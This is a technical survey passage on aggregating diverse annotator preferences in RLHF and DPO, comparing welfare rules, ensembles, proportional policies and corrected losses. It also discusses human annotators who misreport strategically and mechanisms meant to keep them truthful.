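The table gives win rates against the original model, judged by the first group's criteria and by the second group's, in the Tulu2-7B experiments described earlier. The ratios are the proportions of the two groups in the pooled reward's training data.

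| Groups differ over | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Length | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendliness | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The second group's average win rate is 57% with max-min training, 45% with pooling at 10:1, and 53% with pooling at 1:1. The 1:1 comparison is fairer because the max-min rewards also came from a training set with equal numbers from both groups. With 50 prompts per test, the four-point difference in that comparison is within the noise.

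The experiments therefore don't show how max-min training performs when the minority has supplied few comparisons. In that case, most of the method's updates can go toward optimizing the least accurate reward. Mukherjee and colleagues try to correct this weakness in *SharedRep-RLHF* by learning features from all groups together.

### Guarantees for an aggregated reward

Park and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for their own family of rules. They fit personal rewards on a shared representation, as before, and then apply pessimism to the aggregated reward. Theorem 4.1 bounds its loss, measured in the true aggregated reward, by

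C · √( c_α · [ s·log(AN/δ)/(γ²Nn) + (s + log(N/δ))/(γ²n) ] ),

omitting a small regularisation term. This is nearly the same as their bound for personal rewards, with a new factor, c_α, that depends on the rule.

The proof works only for the average reward, at α = 0. It defines c_α through the largest ratio of the error in differences of exp(α·r) to the error in the same differences of r. Rewards of 1 and 0 have the same difference as rewards of 0 and −1, but for nonzero α the differences of their exponentials are not equal. The error in r can therefore be zero when the error in exp(α·r) is not, which makes the ratio infinite.

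A developer who knows the levels of the rewards as well as their differences can get a simpler guarantee. If the estimate of every person's reward for every response is accurate to within e, the logarithmic form of the aggregated reward is also accurate to within e, for any α. A policy that maximises the estimated aggregate therefore loses at most 2e compared with the best policy. This bound also holds in the limiting case where the aggregate is the minimum of people's rewards.

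Theorem 4.2 states that for s above 6, enough comparisons and any α, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times C·√(s/n). The proof reuses the hard cases for personal rewards and adds up the individual losses. Like the lower bound for the product in the previous section, it doesn't account for what a learner gains from combining people's comparisons. The argument therefore seems to support only √(s/(Nn)) at α = 0, and it remains open how much harder an aggregated reward is to learn.

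### Ensembles that match the split in opinion

Some methods keep several rewards instead of maximising a single welfare number. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each reward a weight and train a policy on it. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the rewards that favour a equals the share of annotators who choose a. The developer can show users answers from all the policies, let each user pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

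Calibration requires only anonymous data, because the rewards don't have to match real annotator types. A small ensemble is enough. If we draw k annotators at random and give their rewards equal weight, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 rewards is typically within 10 percentage points of the true shares. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exactly known choice rates.

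Halpern and colleagues also prove that, given enough pairs in the data, an ensemble's error on those pairs is close to its error on new ones, apart from a constant that is the same for all ensembles. With four linear rewards on 4,096 features, bringing the two squared errors within 0.1 of each other takes several billion pairs.

A further theorem limits the weight of outliers, which are rewards that disagree with far more annotators than necessary. For any t of at least 2 and an ensemble with squared error ε, rewards whose rate of disagreement exceeds t times the lowest achievable rate plus (t + 1)√ε have a total weight of at most 1/(t − 1). The developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration. The bound is informative only when annotators nearly agree. If the best reward disagrees with a quarter of the votes, ε is 0.01 and t is 2.5, the theorem only guarantees that rewards contradicting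 more than 97.5% of votes have at most two-thirds of the weight.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, and they readjust all the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets with reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four rewards had lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at about six rewards.

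That limit on a single reward assumes the reward predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. A Bradley–Terry reward predicts probabilities, so it can match a 60–40 split without an ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that it yields several distinct policies.

The ensemble also treats careless answers as disagreement. In the earlier 80–20 example, annotators choose b 27.2% of the time, so a calibrated ensemble gives 27.2% of its weight to rewards that favour b, although only 20% of people prefer it.

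### Giving each favourite its share

Another approach is to give each response a probability in line with the share of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do this with anonymous comparisons, assuming that everyone has a strict ranking and never makes errors. People whose favourite is a choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed a's lowest win rate against any other response. Call that lowest rate t(a). The policy is

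π(a) = t(a) / Σ_b t(b).

Every response then gets at least 1/Σ_b t(b) of the share of people who like it best, and the developer can calculate this fraction from the data.

No method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a fraction above 2/m in every population with m responses. If half the people have some ranking and the other half have its reverse, the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever the ranking is. Any two responses could therefore be the two favourites, each with a share of one half. To guarantee each favourite a fraction x of its share, the policy must give every response a probability of at least x/2. The probabilities add up to 1, so x is at most 2/m.

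The bound can fail if people make errors in their choices. In the 80–20 example, 80% of people like a best, but a wins only 72.8% of comparisons, so t(a) is below the share it is supposed to bound.

Proportional alignment also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer a to b, a rule that follows the majority never chooses b, even though 49% prefer it. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying t(a) by exp(κ·t(a)) before normalising. At κ = 0 this gives the proportional policy, and as κ grows, the policy increasingly favours the response with the highest t(a).

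The first test of the proportional policy used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The policy's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, and it gave every favourite a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who favoured it. Ordinary RLHF won 78% of the time but gave some favourites no probability. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ten colours, the smallest ratio of probability to share was 9% for the proportional policy and zero for DPO, with win rates against the original model of 62% and 86%. On two sets of more realistic prompts, the proportional policy's win rates were within one percentage point of DPO's. The smallest ratio rose from 38% with DPO to 50% with the proportional policy when groups differed over style, but only from 13% to 14% when they differed over expertise.

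Proportional alignment uses only first choices, so it can leave out a compromise. In the first example, group 1 likes a best and group 2 likes c best, so a perfectly proportional policy gives a and c half the time each and never gives b. Always giving b keeps the sum of utilities at 6 but raises their product from 7.4 to 8 and their minimum from 1.75 to 2.

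## Training one policy without reward models

Most of the rules in the previous section combine rewards that the developer has already learned. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips reward learning and fits the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, treating λ·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) as the reward of response a. If everyone shares one reward, the policy that fits best with unlimited data also maximises that reward under the KL penalty.

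For a pair of responses a and b, let h be the difference between the rewards that the policy implies. Let d_u be the true difference for annotators of type u, and d̄ the average of d_u over the population. The best policy for the average reward has h = d̄. DPO instead fits h so that σ(h) matches the pooled choice rate, which is the average of σ(d_u). Shirali and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to this step, because averaging σ(d_u) is not the same as applying σ to d̄. In the 80–20 example, d̄ is 1.2 but DPO learns h = 0.99. With several responses, DPO ranks them by Borda count, as a pooled reward does.

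### Anonymous comparisons

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the fitted reward gets wrong, and it needs no information about the annotators. The reward with the fewest errors ranks responses by their average reward across annotators, provided that most annotators prefer the response with the higher average in every pair.

Two equally common types always meet this condition, so the method would fix the earlier example in which the order of a and b depended on the share of response c in the data. It would not fix the summary-length example, where the majority prefers the medium summary. The condition excludes such populations, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for anonymous data. Another limitation is that counting errors recovers only the order of the responses, while a policy trained with a KL penalty also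 depends on the size of the differences between them.

### Two comparisons from the same person

If the data link at least two comparisons to each annotator, Shirali and colleagues can correct DPO for disagreement. They expand each type's choice rate around the average difference:

σ(d_u) ≈ σ(d̄) + σ′(d̄)(d_u − d̄) + ½σ″(d̄)(d_u − d̄)².

The middle term disappears in the average over types because the deviations cancel. This leaves

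pooled rate ≈ σ(d̄) + ½σ″(d̄)·V,

where V is the variance of d_u across the population. The corrected method fits σ(h) + (α/2)·σ″(h)·V to the comparisons instead of σ(h). The theory suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Since σ″ is negative when its argument is positive, disagreement pulls the predicted rate towards 50%, and the fit compensates with a larger h.

To estimate V, the developer trains a second model to predict how often one person makes both of two given choices. When both choices are a over b, the prediction estimates the average of σ(d_u)². Subtracting the square of the pooled rate gives the variance of the types' choice rates. Dividing by σ′(d̄)², with d̄ estimated from the current policy, converts this into a variance of rewards. No annotator has to judge the same pair twice, as long as the second model generalises across pairs.

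The next table shows what each method learns about one pair with unlimited data, α = 1 and the true value of V.

| Types' reward differences | Average | DPO | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5, equally common | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 3 and −1, equally common | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 2 for 80%, −2 for 20% | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.69 |

The correction is accurate when the types differ little and lie symmetrically around their average. In the 80–20 population, it more than doubles the error. Smaller rewards wouldn't help much there, because the population is asymmetric and the third-order term that the expansion drops matters as much as the one it keeps.

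The correction also can't reverse the order of a pair that DPO gets wrong. For a fixed V, the predicted rate always rises with h only if αV is below 4. In that case, the rate exceeds 50% exactly when h is positive. In the summary-length example, where V is 3.6 for the medium summary against either of the others, the correction keeps the medium summary first and widens its lead from 0.013 to 0.11. At λ = 0.1, the medium summary's share of answers rises from 36% to 60%, further from the ideal 2%. If αV is above 4, several values of h can fit the same rate, some with opposite signs.

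Shirali and colleagues had better results in a simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of annotator had favourite responses ten places apart. The average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, while DPO favoured responses near the middle one. With α = 1 the corrected policy already favoured the outer responses, and a larger α brought it closer to the best policy.

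### A label from every type

Now suppose that K equally common types each label every item, an item being a prompt with two responses. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can then learn the best policy for the average reward from the unanimous items alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, so the odds that everyone chooses a rather than b are the product of e^(d_u) over the types. Hence

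P(all choose a, given that all agree) = σ(Σ_u d_u) = σ(K·d̄).

The developer runs DPO on the unanimous items with K·h in place of h. This loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it leads to the right policy.

Using only the unanimous items corrects the order in the summary-length example. The three types value the short summary over the medium one by −1, 3 and −1. All three choose the short summary on 6.9% of items and the medium one on 2.5%, so the short summary is chosen in 73% of the unanimous items. This gives log-odds of 1, and dividing by the three types gives 1/3, which is the correct average difference.

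The loss discards every item on which the types disagree. If ten types independently choose the first response with probability 0.7, they agree on only 2.8% of items. Even the unanimous items contain little information about the size of the difference, because about 4,800 of them favour the first response for each one that favours the second. The last column below gives the number of items needed to estimate d̄ from unanimous items, relative to the number needed when the developer estimates each type's choice rate separately, assuming large samples.

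| Types | Unanimous items | Relative number of items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 17% | 18 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3,600 |

### Why no loss can use the disagreements

Theorem 6.2 of Shirali and colleagues states that with more than three annotator types, every consistent loss discards the items on which the types disagree. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, equally common types, and a loss that sums one term per item. Each term may depend only on the item's labels and on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to its two responses.

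Their proof first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through h. If the loss is consistent, its expected slope must be zero at h = d̄, whatever the types' choice rates are. With at least four types, the proof can make all but two almost certain of their choices, with at least one favoring each option, so that the types disagree however the other two vote. Varying the two remaining choice rates then forces the slope to be zero for each pattern of disagreement, so items on which the types disagree have no influence on the policy.

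A shorter argument shows that the theorem holds for two or three types as well. With two types, let P and Q be their odds of choosing a. The average difference is ½·log(PQ), so it stays the same if P changes while the product PQ = ρ is fixed. Let g_ab be the slope of the loss when the first type chooses a and the second chooses b, and define the other slopes in the same way. After division by the probability that both choose b, the condition is

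ρ·g_aa + P·g_ab + (ρ/P)·g_ba + g_bb = 0 for every P.

Only the two middle terms vary with P, and they vary differently, so g_ab and g_ba must both be zero. The same reasoning works for more types, because each pattern of disagreement corresponds to a different product of odds.

### Tests of the unanimous loss

Shirali and colleagues tested this loss in their Llama-3-8B experiment on response length. The table gives the share of test pairs that each method ordered the same way as the average reward.

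| | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Reward implied by the trained policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels improved both by 4.3 percentage points, or 368 test pairs. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much data would be lost by requiring unanimous labels. Real annotators may repeat their answers when asked the same question again.

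The choice between a reward model and direct training mattered much more here. A reward model fitted to pooled labels beat the policy trained on unanimous labels by 18 points.

### Separate rewards followed by DPO

In response to their theorem, Shirali and colleagues propose a practical method that brings reward models back but still avoids reinforcement learning. The developer fits a reward for each type, averages the rewards, relabels the comparisons using the average and runs DPO on the new labels. This uses every original label and is consistent if the developer can learn each type's reward. The new labels should be random, with a chosen over b with probability σ(d̄), or the loss should weight both possible labels by their probabilities. If the response with the higher average reward were always labeled as preferred, DPO would have no finite best fit and would keep widening the gap between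 the two responses' implicit rewards.

This approach requires training and storing K reward models, one for each type. Ten separate models of 8 billion parameters each have 80 billion parameters in total. If all types share one network and differ only in the output layer, ten types with 4,096 features need only about 41,000 extra parameters. In either case, it must be possible to infer each annotator's type from the data.

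### DPO with unknown types

Chidambaram and colleagues handle unlabelled types by combining DPO with expectation-maximisation (EM). Their method, EM-DPO, follows the standard EM procedure for grouping annotators but trains a policy for each type instead of a reward model. In each round, it retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that policy's type.

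Identical starting policies with equal shares would never separate, because each would receive the same update. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from groups found by k-means clustering, and they warn that EM can still stop at a saddle point. (Their algorithm box also leaves λ out of the choice probabilities, although the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

EM-DPO produces K policies. If they are accurate, the best single policy for the average reward gives each response a probability proportional to the product of π_u(a|x)^(w_u) over the types. In the 80–20 example, this policy produces response a 76.9% of the time, which is the correct rate. A developer can't easily calculate the product for all possible texts, but can use the rewards implied by the K policies to relabel comparisons for another round of DPO.

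### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues choose a different objective for the single policy. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one, leaving out the KL term. The objective is to minimise the sum of the largest regret, with negative values counted as zero, and the shared policy's KL penalty. Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, so this objective avoids the arbitrary zero points that affect max-min training, but it still requires the types' rewards to be on a common scale.

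Minimising the largest regret can give a different policy from minimising the largest subgroup gap. While regrets are positive, the objective for each type equals its subgroup gap plus λ·KL(π_u⋆ ‖ π_ref), and this added term favours types whose own best policy is far from the reference. Suppose one type values a over b by 4 and another values b over a by 1, with λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The policy that minimises the largest regret then chooses a 84% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy that minimises the largest gap.

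Optimising the objective exactly means generating new responses throughout training and scoring them with all K policies. Chidambaram and colleagues offer two cheaper versions:

- **Reweighted DPO** gives more weight to annotators from types with high regret, trains for a few batches and updates the weights. For any fixed weights, this is still pooled DPO on a reweighted population, so it inherits the problems of pooling. It has no convergence guarantee.
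- **A mixture of the type policies** needs no further training. Finding the best mixture is a small zero-sum game, and after T rounds the error is of order log K·log T/T. But a mixture can miss a compromise. In the first example of Zhong and colleagues with ε = 0.1 and no KL term, always giving C costs everyone 0.1, while the best mixture of the two groups' favourites costs everyone 0.5.

### Tests of EM-DPO

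Besides the personality phrases described earlier, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from four countries to simulate 1,500 training users who answered 32 questions each. They trained Mistral 7B and reported the EM-DPO policy that best suited each country.

| Country | Share of users | Pooled DPO | EM-DPO | Known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
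| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than pooling for two countries and less accurate for the other two. Even training on known countries improved average accuracy by only one point, so there was little to gain. Reward differences between chosen and rejected answers were 29% to 39% larger with EM-DPO than with pooling. The larger differences may reflect either a better fit to each country or overconfidence.

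The reweighted version of the regret objective gave clearer improvements in the largest regret of any inferred type.

| Single policy | Opinion polls | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted DPO | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Pooled DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of type policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

These regrets use the rewards implied by the EM-DPO policies, so they are only as reliable as the inferred types. With one choice per person in the personality data, those types were far from accurate. The validation procedure also selected four types for that dataset, although it contained only three personalities.

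Even without reward models, EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, K, and its computing time grows at least that fast. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors, so five rounds with four separate policies would take about five hours. Training the single policy with 20 rounds of reweighting would take about six more hours.

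## When annotators misreport to sway the result

The guarantees so far assume that annotators answer according to their own rewards. If everyone shares one reward, nobody has a reason to misreport, because each annotator wants the same policy as the developer. When different rewards are combined, annotators have a reason to exaggerate, because a truthful report moves the policy only part of the way towards their favourite and an exaggerated report moves it further.

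Suppose the developer averages five annotators' rewards. The first values a over b by 1, and the other four value b over a by 0.5. The table shows what happens if the first annotator exaggerates, assuming unlimited data, a uniform reference policy and λ = 0.1.

| Difference the first annotator acts on | Their rate of choosing a | Average difference | Policy's chance of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 73% | −0.2 | 12% |
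| 3 | 95% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1.0 | 99.995% |

In the last row, the average equals the annotator's own reward difference, so the policy is exactly the one they would choose for themselves. Answering as if their difference were 3 already raises their reward by 0.76 and lowers each of the others' by 0.38. The annotator lies only by choosing *a* more reliably than their true reward implies, which looks the same in the data as a strong preference.

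The others can exaggerate too. If all five act as if their difference were 3 in their preferred direction, the average becomes −1.8. The average then depends only on how many annotators prefer each option, not on how strongly they prefer it.

### Misreporting in pooled data

Annotators can still gain by misreporting when their comparisons are pooled. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a pooled linear reward when the deployed policy faces the same pairs as the annotators and chooses between the two responses at the fitted rates. Each annotator's benefit then rises in proportion to how often they choose the response they prefer, so their best strategy is to choose it every time. Once everyone does this, no one can gain by misreporting further. On average, the policy has the same effect on everyone's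 welfare as letting a randomly chosen annotator decide each case.

If the policy instead always gives the response with the highest Borda count, annotators can also gain by lying about how they rank the responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this observation to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose three of five error-free annotators rank a first, b second and c last, while the other two rank b first, a second and c last. With uniform sampling, a wins 80% of its comparisons with other responses and b wins 70%. If the two annotators claim to prefer c to a, a's win rate falls to 60% while b's stays at 70%, so the policy gives b.

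### What strategyproofness costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no annotator can raise their own expected reward by answering as if they had a different reward, whatever data the others supply. A method is ε-strategyproof if an annotator can gain at most ε this way. Under this definition, truthful answers include the usual Bradley–Terry errors, so an annotator who always picks the response they think is better counts as misreporting, although most people would call that honest.

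Methods that learn a separate reward for each annotator can give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose that option a is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, while option b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. Max-min training picks a. If the first annotator pretends that a is worth 0, max-min training picks b, and the first annotator gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. The same lie works if the developer maximises the sum of the rewards and b is worth 0 to the second annotator.

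Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single liar can reduce the average reward almost to zero under the pessimistic welfare method of Zhong and colleagues. The liar claims to care, as strongly as the rules allow, about a feature that nobody values. In this example, the other annotators' preferences are so weak that their combined strength is slightly less than that of the liar's claim. A large group with strong preferences would be harder to overrule.

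Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce average reward. According to the paper's lower bound, with N annotators and rewards between 0 and 1, any strategyproof method loses at least (N−1)/N in average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, which they value at 1. They all value one compromise response at almost 1 and every other response at almost 0. Choosing the compromise earns an average reward of almost 1. Choosing a random annotator's favourite is strategyproof but earns only about 0.1.

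The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if one voter always gets their way. For randomised policies, the proof relies on a later theorem by Gibbard, but there is a gap. Gibbard's theorem requires that no voter can gain by lying under any rewards that fit their ranking, whereas the proof checks only one set of rewards per ranking. The proof therefore establishes the bound for deterministic policies, but randomised ones need a further argument.

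In theory, letting a random annotator decide each case can lose an unlimited amount of welfare, because a weak majority preference can override a small group's very strong one. The loss may be smaller in real populations. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted models to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets, the method lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, though it left some chatbot annotators worse off than a coin toss would. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how strongly they felt, not in which option they preferred.

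Kim and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for their proportional policy. If each group cares only about the probability of its favourite response, its best strategy is to name that favourite truthfully. A group may still gain by lying about the other responses, but the gain is bounded.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own lower bound by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. It must be able to combine any achievable average length with any achievable average technicality, for example, so the possible combinations form a box. Their algorithm then works as follows:

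1. Fit each annotator's reward weights separately by maximum likelihood, and form a confidence set around each fit.
2. Pick one weight vector from every set and take the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible choice of vectors.
3. Choose the policy with the best value under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose first that the developer knows the weights exactly. The best policy then sets each feature to its highest or lowest level, depending only on the sign of the median weight. An annotator who wants more of a feature already has a positive weight, so exaggerating it doesn't change the median's sign. In the five-annotator example, the median difference is −0.5 whether the first annotator reports 1, 3 or 7.

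With finite data, a lie can gain an annotator at most a constant times

κ · √((d + log(N/δ))/n),

where κ is the annotator's coverage coefficient for the worst-covered policy. Covering the best policy isn't enough here, because a lie could lead to any policy. Small gains remain possible because pessimism keeps a feature neutral when its median weight could be either positive or negative. An annotator with a weak preference can exaggerate to settle the sign.

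The box assumption is unrealistic for language models. If a prompt has three candidate responses whose features don't lie on a line, the possible averages form a triangle rather than a box. With thousands of correlated features, the assumption can hold only approximately, and when it fails, the median no longer guarantees that reporting honestly is an annotator's best strategy.

### The loss that more comparisons do not remove

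If everyone is truthful, the paper bounds the suboptimality in average reward by a constant times

√(d·log(N/δ)/N) + N · C · √((d + log(N/δ))/n),

where C is the largest coverage coefficient of any annotator for the best policy. The first term is the cost of replacing the mean with the median. It doesn't depend on n, so it remains however many comparisons each person makes. With 100 annotators, ten features and δ = 0.05, it is 0.87 before constants. Reducing the second term to 0.1 with C = 1 takes about 18 million comparisons per annotator. Recruiting more people lowers the first term but raises the second unless n grows at least as fast as N².

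The first term is also too optimistic. In the earlier population, 60% value a over b by 1 and 40% value b over a by 3. The average difference is −0.6, which favors b, but the median is 1, so the median rule picks a. This lowers the average reward by 0.6, however many annotators or comparisons there are. The bound relies on a lemma that the median of a large sample is close to its mean, which is true for symmetric populations but not for skewed ones.

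Under the box assumption, the median rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it resists exaggeration only because it ignores how strong annotators' preferences are.

### When all annotators agree

If all annotators have the same reward, the median equals the mean and the first term disappears, but the second still has its factor of N. A pooled fit to all Nn comparisons has an error of order C·√(d/(Nn)), which for 100 annotators is 1,000 times smaller than the second term.

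The factor of N arises because the proof replaces the true weights with estimates one annotator at a time and adds up the N errors. With a single feature, the errors don't need to be added, because if every estimate is within e of its true value, the median of the estimates is within e of the true median. With d uncorrelated and equally well covered features, the same reasoning increases the error by at most a factor of √d. The factor of N therefore seems to be an artefact of the proof when N exceeds √d.

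This method would be less accurate than pooling even with a sharper proof, because the method's pessimistic allowance for error does not shrink as more annotators join. Annotators who agree have no reason to lie, so a developer with good evidence of agreement should pool.

### Paying for truthful reports

Park and colleagues use payments to make truth the best strategy. Each annotator reports a probability for every answer to a question, such as 60% for a and 40% for b. The developer publishes the distribution with the smallest total distance from the reports. With suitable distances, this reproduces the paper's family of aggregation rules. (The geometric mean requires the divergence KL(aggregate ‖ report). The opposite order gives the ordinary average.)

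The payments follow the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which people pay for the harm their participation does to others. Annotator i pays

(others' total distance from the aggregate) − (the smallest total distance they could have had without i).

The paper assumes that each annotator wants to minimize the sum of the payment they make and the distance between their true opinion and the aggregate. Truthful reporting is then optimal whatever the others report.

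For example, suppose one annotator's true probability for a is 60%, four others report 20%, and distance is the squared difference in the probability of a. The aggregate is then the average report.

| Report | Aggregate | Distance from own opinion | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the truth) | 28% | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| 100% | 36% | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |

Without the payment, exaggerating would be better. With it, the truth costs less.

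This depends on every annotator trading closeness to their opinion against money at the assumed rate. If the annotator in the example values closeness differently, their best report changes.

| Value of closeness relative to money | Best report | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| As assumed | 60% | 28% |
| Twice as much | 87% | 33% |
| Ten times as much | 100% | 36% |

The first row probably describes many paid annotators, who want the fee and have little stake in the model. The mechanism encourages them to guess what others will report. People with a strong interest in the outcome still exaggerate.

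Ordinary annotation work also fits the assumptions poorly in other ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This gives annotators a reason to predict the researchers' answers, whatever their own opinions. The mechanism also requires several people to judge the same question, and it charges annotators instead of paying them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax or companies could use negative payments. A deduction from a fixed fee would be more practical, if annotators accepted it.

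Other payment schemes do not require annotators to care about the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward truthful subjective answers when nobody can check them directly.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, motivate workers with influence instead of payments, giving more weight to those whose past reports proved accurate. They prove that workers then report truthfully and that regret over T rounds grows only like √T, while under median aggregation it grows in proportion to T. But their method needs questions whose answers the developer can later verify, such as whether a road was congested, and a preference between two styles of answer can't be verified this way.

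### Evidence of strategic behaviour

People do change their behaviour to influence what an AI system learns. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI changed them to instil the behaviour they wanted. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. In a related paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, the same researchers report that people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. These participants cared about the system's behaviour, as the theory assumes, but they were not competing with other annotators to influence an aggregate.

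Users of recommendation systems behave more like the annotators in the theory. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied people using a custom music player, and nearly half of them reported adapting their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignored content they liked so that the system would not recommend too much of it. In studies cited by Hao and Duan, many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks.

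None of these studies found annotators misreporting preferences to steer a language model. A more ordinary problem is described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

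Inconsistency of this kind can bias a model even when no annotator is acting strategically, and a strategic annotator may look unusually consistent. Existing labels are therefore poor evidence of whether annotators are misreporting to sway the result. A developer could test this directly by telling a random half of the annotators how their answers will be combined, then checking whether they choose differently from the rest.
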